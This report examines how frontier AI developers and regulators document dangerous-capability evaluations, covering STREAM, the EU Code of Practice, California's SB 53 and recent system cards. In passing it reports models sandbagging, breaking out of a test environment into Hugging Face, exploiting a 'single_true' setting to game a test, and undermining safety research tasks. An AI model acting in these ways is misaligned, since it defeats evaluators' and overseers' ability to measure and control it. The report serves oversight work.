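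The industry has its own scheme for deciding what to withhold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts information into three tiers:

- Developers can publish the research question, the general method, an example task, the participants' backgrounds, the main results and the study's limitations.
- They should share complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation only within trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers.
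- They should keep specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private question sets to themselves and those who need them to manage the risk, sometimes including government agencies.

The two schemes agree on much of what should be public, including example questions and human baselines, but they conflict over elicitation. STREAM's full level requires the model report to describe elicitation methods in detail unless they are sensitive. The Forum places such detail in the second tier and suggests publishing only general principles or the hours staff spent. According to a footnote, many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation methods to be public, but they did not reach a consensus.

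That is a large loss for outside readers, since poor elicitation is one of the easiest ways to get a reassuring score. The Forum partly acknowledges this, noting that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help anyone do harm. If the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense for security, but the public would see the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

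### Who did the testing, and can a computer read the result?

Whereas STREAM concentrates on the test, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the auditors and the circumstances of their work. Its checklist has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, what safeguards protected the audit's integrity, and what review the audit received. Under each heading, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

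The headings on access and integrity add the most to STREAM. An outside team with two days and an ordinary user account may find nothing because it lacked the time and access it needed. A team that hopes for another contract may have an incentive not to search thoroughly. The checklist therefore covers the time and computing power available, how the developer selected the auditors, who paid them, and what any confidentiality agreement stopped them from publishing. It also covers what changes to the model would make the findings obsolete.

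Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023–2025 on each heading, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. None of the reports explained when its findings would expire. Like STREAM, their scoring covers only disclosure, so a report that discloses that it had no outside review and justifies this can get full marks for review.

Some evaluators have started to set rules for themselves. SecureBio follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard on independence and transparency and has published its own reports on models it tested before their release. An attestation from an organization with published rules of this kind would be easier to trust than one from an unknown consultant.

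*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rarely keep up with documentation they have to fill in by hand. Its system automatically collects published results and test descriptions and puts them into a common schema of 28 fields (the match with STREAM's 28 criteria is a coincidence). By June 2026, the system covered 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results.

The system links each score to a specific version of a test, a subset of that version and a scoring rule, so readers can see exactly what a claim such as "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" (a well-known mathematics test) refers to. It also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether differences in setup or large gaps between scores make comparison doubtful. It assigns no grades or pass marks.

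Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they checked were missing at least one basic setting, such as the answer length limit or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. No test in the collection had a link to a pre-registration. Most of these are ordinary tests of ability, so the figures describe AI evaluation in general, not dangerous capability assessments. The schema would make Fernhill's entry searchable and flag missing settings, but it has no equivalent of STREAM's detailed questions about attackers and what a score could rule out.

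*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal with a confusingly similar name, is much shorter. It calls for a brief summary wherever people find a model. It lets developers choose the benchmarks but asks them to obtain each score with a plain prompt that contains no worked examples, so that readers can compare models. Such scores are useful to someone choosing a model for translation, but for a dangerous capability they often understate what the model can do.

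### Beyond question sets in biology

As of October 2025, STREAM was still in its first version, which covered only chemical and biological benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company could therefore get full marks on STREAM with more than half of its biological testing unexamined.

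Other groups have written proposals, separate from STREAM, for related areas. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for judging the protections around a model, which STREAM covers only as a test condition. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* provides a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally.

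For human uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice, based on interviews with people who had run them. Much of it concerns problems that question sets don't have. Participants in the group without AI can still use a chatbot at home or see AI answers in ordinary search results. Participants with AI often use it less than the researchers expected, so the result depends on how much training they received. Company employees are convenient participants but may have more technical skill than the attackers they represent. A study's report should therefore explain who counted as a novice, what training each group had, and how the researchers watched for cheating.

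## Which codes, laws and official guidance already work this way?

STREAM and the other checklists are voluntary proposals. Public authorities have adopted many of the same items, but their measures vary in how binding they are. The European Union regulates both how developers test and what they report, and it can fine them. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their own safety rules. The US standards agency, an international network of public institutes and the British government offer advice. The White House has an unpublished testing framework and a two-page agreement with six companies.

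### Who follows the EU Code, and for which risks?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

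Signing the Code is one way to meet these duties. Developers may also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that departed from the Code would therefore not automatically be breaking the law, but it would probably have to show that it complied with the Act some other way.

The Code fixes part of the threat model by requiring every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, and they write their own scenarios for each risk. Fernhill would have to examine cyberattacks, but it would choose the gang and the hospital in its scenario itself.

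Signatories also set their own thresholds. For each of the four risks, a signatory defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including possible under-elicitation. It may not proceed until the risk is acceptable. No official number defines "acceptable", so two signatories with the same result could reach different decisions and both comply.

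### How must signatories test?

Appendix 3 of the chapter contains most of the conduct duty. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test itself. A developer can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs and questions that were not in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions produce a consistent result.

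Fernhill's hacking test would do fairly well on internal validity, because its staff tuned the prompts on some excerpts and scored the model on others. External validity is harder to demonstrate, since a short excerpt of code is very unlike a live hospital network. But under the glossary, documenting such differences is one way to demonstrate it, so Fernhill might be able to satisfy the Code by describing the gap carefully, without building a more realistic test.

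The elicitation rule requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as deliberately performing poorly on a test (sandbagging). Developers must also match the skill of likely attackers and the tools and software they expect people to use with the model. If Fernhill planned to sell its model as a coding agent with a command line, testing it in a bare chat window would not satisfy the rule.

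The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is whatever the providers of these models accept as the best method at the time. The required level can therefore rise without a new law, but the regulated companies help to determine it. The Code's preamble also allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, so a developer doesn't need an expensive human study for a model that plainly cannot help anyone cause harm.

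Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior, so a developer that ran only fixed question sets would not comply.

Under the Code, evaluators must have relevant expertise, such as a PhD, three years of work in the field, or experience developing a widely used evaluation method. They must have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the score. They must also have enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

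That period covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analyzing the results. In Fernhill's biology test, two weeks of work on prompts and nine working days of interpretation add up to 19 working days, not counting the time needed to write the questions. STREAM would allow two days if the developer disclosed it. Under the Code, that would be hard to defend for a new test, although the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum.

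Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless an exemption applies or a genuine search finds nobody qualified.

These requirements apply to the full assessment, which a developer must complete, at a minimum, before putting a model on the market. During development, it may use lighter tests that don't have to meet Appendix 3, but it must look more closely if they point to a problem. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months before fully assessing it.

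### What do the AI Office and the public see?

Signatories send the detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and human baselines, and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings. If one version of a hacking test gave a reassuring result and another gave an alarming one, the signatory would have to report both.

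The report must also justify the decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles STREAM's requirement to state what would have changed the conclusion, except that the Code's requirement covers future conditions. Appendix 3 does not explicitly require pre-registration.

The rule on samples is unusual because it gives officials raw material and not just the developer's account of it. But the required minimum of five per evaluation is a small number. Suppose a model refused 10 of 100 questions and the developer failed to mention it. The chance that five random samples include at least one refusal is

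$$1-\frac{\binom{90}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}\approx 0.42$$

so officials would see no refusals more often than not. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and a single refusal would give it a reason to.

Developers must send the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. They must keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. They generally update the report for their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

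The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but can omit the samples, baselines and details of elicitation, so a developer could meet the EU's reporting duty and still score badly on STREAM.

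### When do lighter duties apply?

A developer can claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The developer must also have no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must raise no materially different risk scenario, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk.

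If the claim holds, the developer can skip independent evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary, but it must still justify the claim in its Model Report. The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a familiar model, which would otherwise use up scarce testing time.

The exemption has two weaknesses. The first is saturation, where two models get equal scores because a benchmark is too easy for both. The Code reduces this problem by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks. The second is gradual drift. Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and an exempted model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. McCaslin and colleagues warned about the same pattern when developers use earlier models as baselines. Several small gains could add up to a large one without any outside evaluator having tested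 the later models.

The Code also lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still finish its assessment before release, and in the meantime it must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk. The interim report can leave out the evaluation results, so people may be using a model for up to about three weeks before officials see the test results behind the developer's argument that it is safe.

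### What has the EU enforced since August 2026?

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

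On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of these companies, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

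It is unclear whether the office can check many assessments closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit. They pointed to the UK's institute, which had recruited leading experts even though it had no regulation to enforce.

Officials can also miss events that fall outside a Model Report. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

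### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves developers much freer. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the idea is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies then check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy, because legislators risk fixing bad rules in place if they act now and leaving the public exposed if they wait.

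The main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they assess them and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

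SB 53 does impose a duty on conduct, but each company decides most of what that duty requires. If Fernhill's framework promised thorough elicitation by people as skilled as the attackers, a test with one plain prompt would be a violation. If the framework promised only "regular testing of cyber capabilities", the same test could comply. Specific promises therefore create more legal risk than vague ones, which gives company lawyers a reason to remove the specifics. Fear of public embarrassment may discourage vagueness, since anyone can read the framework.

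SB 53's reporting duty is also looser than the EU's, with no list of required statistics, baselines or samples. Fernhill's three-sentence report on its biology test, which gave a score of 44% and called it "well below expert level", might count as a summary. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor could argue that Fernhill misled readers by leaving out the biology graduates, who scored lower than the model. Fernhill could answer that it sincerely considered experts the right comparison.

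Some of this depends on how California applies the law. Ziosi and colleagues write that the level of detail in the frameworks is one of the choices the state makes at the start of implementation, and they think California needs more capacity for evaluation.

SB 53 has reportedly inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Those penalties are still small compared with fines set as a percentage of global turnover.

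### Official guidance on running a test

NIST AI 800-2 is the US standards agency's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and its comment period closed in March 2026. In July, NAAIMES completed its own best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced during a meeting in Seoul. The NAAIMES document builds on NIST's draft and refers evaluators to that draft for detail. Neither document is binding, and the NAAIMES one is for independent evaluators, not developers.

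The most useful rule in NAAIMES for this question is that scoring should stay the same while prompts may vary. Whether they may vary depends on the aim: evaluators may change prompts to find out the best each model can do, but should hold them constant to learn how well one particular prompt works.

Suppose two laboratories test different models on Fernhill's 100 code excerpts. One gives credit for locating a flaw, and the other also requires a correct explanation. The second laboratory's model could score lower even if it were more capable. Using the same scoring rules would remove this problem, but the laboratories might still differ in elicitation, so a score of 41 against 35 might reflect a better prompt rather than a better model.

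Under the guidance, evaluators should address this by recording every change to the prompts or settings, including any they later discarded, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the grading, together with the model version, provider and settings. Fernhill's records would show the plain prompt, the 27, the refusals and each step on the way to 41.

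Evaluators should also read the transcripts for problems that an average score can hide. A model may score too high because it found the answers online or exploited a fault in the scoring. If the model states that it recognizes the test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it affects the result. A provider may also be running a weakened version of the model without saying so, so NAAIMES suggests first checking the model's performance against published scores.

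The document covers only automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agent tasks. Fernhill could use it to run its excerpts properly, but not to decide whether a score of 41 should delay the release.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The EU Code allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, and NAAIMES notes that its guidance overlaps with Appendix 3 of the Code. If a developer's testing fell short of that guidance, an EU official deciding whether the testing was state of the art could start by asking why, since EU representatives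 helped write the guidance.

### Britain and Washington

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public testers and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before their release. Britain has no power to make developers cooperate, so the institute depends on their goodwill for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this arrangement has come under threat.

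The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out plans to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. EU signatories may rely on lighter tests during that period.

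The US federal position is harder to classify. The executive order that set up the classified hacking benchmark is closer to prescribing a test than to setting a procedural standard, since the government designs the benchmark and sets the threshold. When the White House finalized its framework for voluntary testing in August, it did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework fixes the tests, the procedure or neither.

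The White House did publish a different accord, which the president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September. It covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, have an external auditor assess them, and report to an independent committee of the board.

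In October, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading developers as a path toward self-regulation, though with several questions still open. The accord resembles management-based regulation, but it creates no regulatory requirements, although the president called it morally binding. None of its four layers sets a level of elicitation, a baseline or a reporting format, and the auditor reports to the board, not the public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so more specific rules could follow.

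### Could one report satisfy them all?

| Instrument | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Who sees the result | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks to examine, quality of testing, contents of the report | Tasks, scenarios, thresholds | AI Office in full; public may get a summary | Fines under the AI Act if the developer has not met its duties another way |
| California's SB 53 | A public framework, obedience to it, a summary of results | Tasks, thresholds, most testing standards | Public | Up to $1 million per violation |
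| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Public and state officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| NIST AI 800-2 and NAAIMES guidance | Recommended steps, common scoring, records | Choice of test, elicitation methods | Whoever the evaluator chooses | Nothing |
| UK institute's plans | Nothing yet | Everything | The institute, if a company gives it access | Nothing |
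| US testing framework | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Government | Undisclosed |
| White House accord | Internal controls, external audit, board oversight | Tests, thresholds, report format | The company's board | No legal penalty |

Much of the same work would count under several of these instruments. The basic document is a safety framework or policy, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that count and compares the policies with guidance in the EU Code and SB 53. A company could develop its policy into the frameworks for both the EU and California.

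A developer could write one full Model Report for the EU's AI Office and publish a shorter version in California, following the stricter rule for each item. The EU report would need random samples and a section on manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specifically cover. The public version would be due at release, as SB 53 requires, even if the developer used the EU's 15-day delay. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" exemption wouldn't excuse the developer from publishing in California either. A developer that reported its biology tests using STREAM's 28 criteria would have much of the material for both versions, but it would still have to cover the other risks and add the random samples.

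Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share private question sets only with those who need them to manage the risk, sometimes including government agencies. The EU's rule on samples also covers private tests, which raises the concern of whether the AI Office can keep them safe.

A US developer that learned its model's score on the American government's classified hacking benchmark might not be able to share it with EU regulators. The EU Code requires developers to report all results relevant to cyber risk, which would plainly include this score. But the Code also permits redactions that national security law requires, so the developer could send Brussels a complete and truthful report with the score blacked out.

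## How much do developers' reports differ today?

Developers' reports on dangerous capabilities differ widely between companies, and sometimes between tests in the same report. The most detailed count, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025), scored three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

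Their scores reflect the industry's better reporting. All three companies had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and their reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some competitors had published no report on their leading models, or had written too little about biology to make scoring worthwhile. All three reports came out before STREAM, so no company could have written its report to fit the criteria.

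### Three reports from spring 2025

For most tests, two authors separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then reviewed the judgments together, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the scores.

Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report met any of the other seven. The total of 16 counts the best entry on each criterion from any of the three companies. On any single test, the o3 report met at most 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report met those 11 criteria on a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long written questions about biological weapons.

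None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. A sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic's report gave Opus 4's score on 33 private "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment.

Other gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores that other researchers had already published, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The humans had taken a harder version of the virology test. The original chart showed a modest improvement over the previous Gemini, but readers couldn't tell from it that the new model could compete with experts.

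Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for its virology test, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but it left out the human baseline that both of them gave. Each company could have filled some of its gaps by following a competitor's example.

### Eight developers in late 2025

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared a wider group of eight developers, recording what their reports mentioned without scoring them. The table shows its findings on chemical and biological testing, with details on elicitation from the institute's separate indicator.

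| Developer and model | Pages cited | Elicitation | Comparison points | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | Tools, several attempts, prompts revised after failures, a version without safety training | Humans and other models | Tested against two of its own thresholds |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 5 | Several methods, but not always which test used which | Humans, including experts | High |
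| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | Varied prompts | Humans, experts and other models | Below its alert threshold |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

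The differences among the top three companies look small compared with the gap between them and the rest. xAI named its biology benchmarks and gave scores. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people attack with such weapons, but didn't describe its method or scope. Z.ai stated only that it had tested the same version it released, and the institute found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

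The pattern for hacking was similar. Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold but not the dangerous level. xAI named its tests and the software it used to run them, Meta described its approach in general terms, and the three Chinese developers disclosed nothing.

A blank in this table means the company published nothing on that point, though it may still have done the testing. The entries are a year old, and these companies may have disclosed more about later models.

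### How much depends on the rater?

The two comparisons differ on Gemini 2.5 Pro's report. The Future of Life Institute says it includes human and expert baselines for biology, while Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts on its benchmarks. The institute may have read a later edition, or it may have counted the experts who judged the model's open-ended answers. Either way, readers of one comparison would get a different idea of what Google DeepMind had disclosed than readers of the other.

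Because the scores depend on raters' judgment, they can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported better, but they are good evidence that Google DeepMind disclosed less. The o3 report's best result is 55% of the applicable criteria and the Opus 4 report's is 48%. If the raters had changed their minds about two criteria on the o3 test, its score would have dropped to 45%, below Opus 4's. Gemini's best result is 26%, and the raters would have had to change four or five judgments to bring it level with Opus 4.

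Even there, some caution is needed because only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, although all three authors later discussed it in detail. The authors had also helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but had some stake in showing that STREAM finds real gaps. They accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores or with the criteria. They give no rate of agreement between raters, which developers should report under STREAM when people grade a model's answers.

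The list of missing items is more reliable than the totals. Raters are unlikely to disagree about whether a report contains a sample question, but the totals also depend on judgments they may dispute, such as whether a report describes elicitation in enough detail.

### Two reports from September 2026

The two leading US developers published new reports within two days of each other: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and a more restricted version of it, Fable 5.1.

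Their threat models for biology are now very similar. Both use a lower level, at which a model could help people with little training make a known weapon, and an upper level, which concerns new weapons that would normally require rare expertise. Each company concluded that its model had reached the lower level but not the upper one. OpenAI also says it thinks novices are held back by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill and an inability to work out why an experiment failed.

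OpenAI uses four tests of that skill for the lower level. It publishes a threshold for each, based on how well experts did.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
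| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because Astra refused many of the questions. On the tacit knowledge test, the two scores differ by 16 questions out of 60, and only the adjusted score is above the threshold. Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four thresholds instead of the three OpenAI reported.

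Counting every refusal as correct is cautious, but SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out. That method would give about 86% on the tacit knowledge test. A reader who overlooked the difference in scoring methods could think the model itself had changed.

OpenAI gives the number of questions, so readers can work out rough uncertainty ranges for the scores. Astra stayed below the threshold on only one test, the published protocols, where its adjusted score of 45.4% has a 95% range of about 36% to 55%. That range just includes the 54% threshold, so Astra might have reached it with a different set of questions. The threshold is also uncertain, because OpenAI sets it at the 80th percentile of 19 experts' scores, and only about four experts score higher.

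This uncertainty didn't matter much to the decision. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the lower level, even though it thought two of the three tests Astra passed might have become too easy. A claim that a model has *not* reached a dangerous level needs stronger evidence, and both companies now make that claim about the upper level.

#### Ruling out the upper level

OpenAI uses four prediction tasks for the upper level, three of them new. In one, Astra predicted how well different coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals, using unpublished laboratory results. The threshold was 0.75; Astra scored 0.42, and a version without safety training scored 0.45. In another, Astra predicted how changes to a human protein would affect its function. The threshold was 0.60; Astra scored 0.40, and the version without safety training scored 0.35. No model reached the threshold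 on any of the four tasks.

OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tasks through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls setting them "difficult". STREAM allows this kind of substitute for a human baseline. Readers can see the threshold and roughly how OpenAI chose it, but they can't check whether 0.75 is the point at which a model becomes useful for designing a pathogen.

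OpenAI has nonetheless disclosed more about what would change its conclusion. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used thresholds for this internally and suggested that it publish them. The Astra report gives a threshold for each biology test but doesn't specify how many tests a model would have to pass before OpenAI changed its overall conclusion.

OpenAI also explained why it was retiring a protein test on which Astra had scored zero. The model was not supposed to know that exactly one of five candidates was correct, but some earlier versions had worked this out from a setting whose name contained "single_true". Without that explanation, readers could have trusted results from the old test.

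In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that relies less on whether a model passes a particular threshold and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic lists studies run by people as well as automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting how well modified viruses assemble. It concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the upper level.

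MCNAIR, which reviewed that conclusion, describes the question as whether the model could replace, or greatly speed up, expert researchers. A handful of test scores can't settle that, so an overall judgment may be more honest. But with an overall judgment, outsiders have a harder time telling what evidence would have led to a different answer.

When a model's score passes a threshold, readers still can't infer what the developer will conclude. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people. OpenAI also suspected that some of its biology tests had become too easy, but it still treated Astra as having reached the lower level. These are different risks, and both companies may be right.

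Readers of Anthropic's report also have to look for part of the argument in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate and partly redacted document from August. It covers Anthropic's models as a group and includes a changed threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A strict rater using STREAM could therefore mark an item as missing even though Anthropic had published it a few weeks earlier.

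#### Elicitation and hacking

OpenAI still says fairly little about how it elicited biology capabilities. It says that it tried a variety of methods and that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. For several tests, it lists the tools Astra had, but not how long staff spent on prompts or which approaches they abandoned. Readers therefore can't compare OpenAI's effort with that of a determined attacker.

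OpenAI gives more detail on hacking. In one exercise, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release.

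OpenAI points out that most research of this kind pairs an AI agent with a human who steers it away from dead ends. An expert attacker with access to Astra might therefore succeed faster than Astra did alone.

OpenAI also published outside results that look less alarming than its own. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still placed Astra at its highest level for cyber capability, partly because its own experts had seen the model break into a hardened browser and operating system. Readers can compare the two findings and judge whether OpenAI was being cautious.

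For most of these tests, developers compare the new model with an earlier one. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is far better than Claude Opus 5 on nearly all of its hacking tests. These comparisons show clearly whether the new model is more capable than the earlier one, but not how either compares with the attackers in a threat model.

When a company's report includes results from an outside group, readers may also question how independent those results are. Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 includes a section by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not biology or hacking. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked without pay and wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it. Readers can therefore take Anthropic's role into account.

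### Can readers trace the published numbers?

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the system card for Anthropic's previous generation of models with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. It did not assess the models themselves.

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or private test methods, and others required a lot of computing power or settings that the public version didn't offer. Simula found similar problems at the other two companies. Anthropic gave more information than the others about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about those leaks.

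Simula's other main complaint is that Anthropic's report disclosed one finding quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. A checklist like STREAM would probably not catch this lack of emphasis, because it covers whether a fact is in the report and not how prominent it is.

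Simula also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. An outside tester who didn't know about it could underestimate what the model can do.

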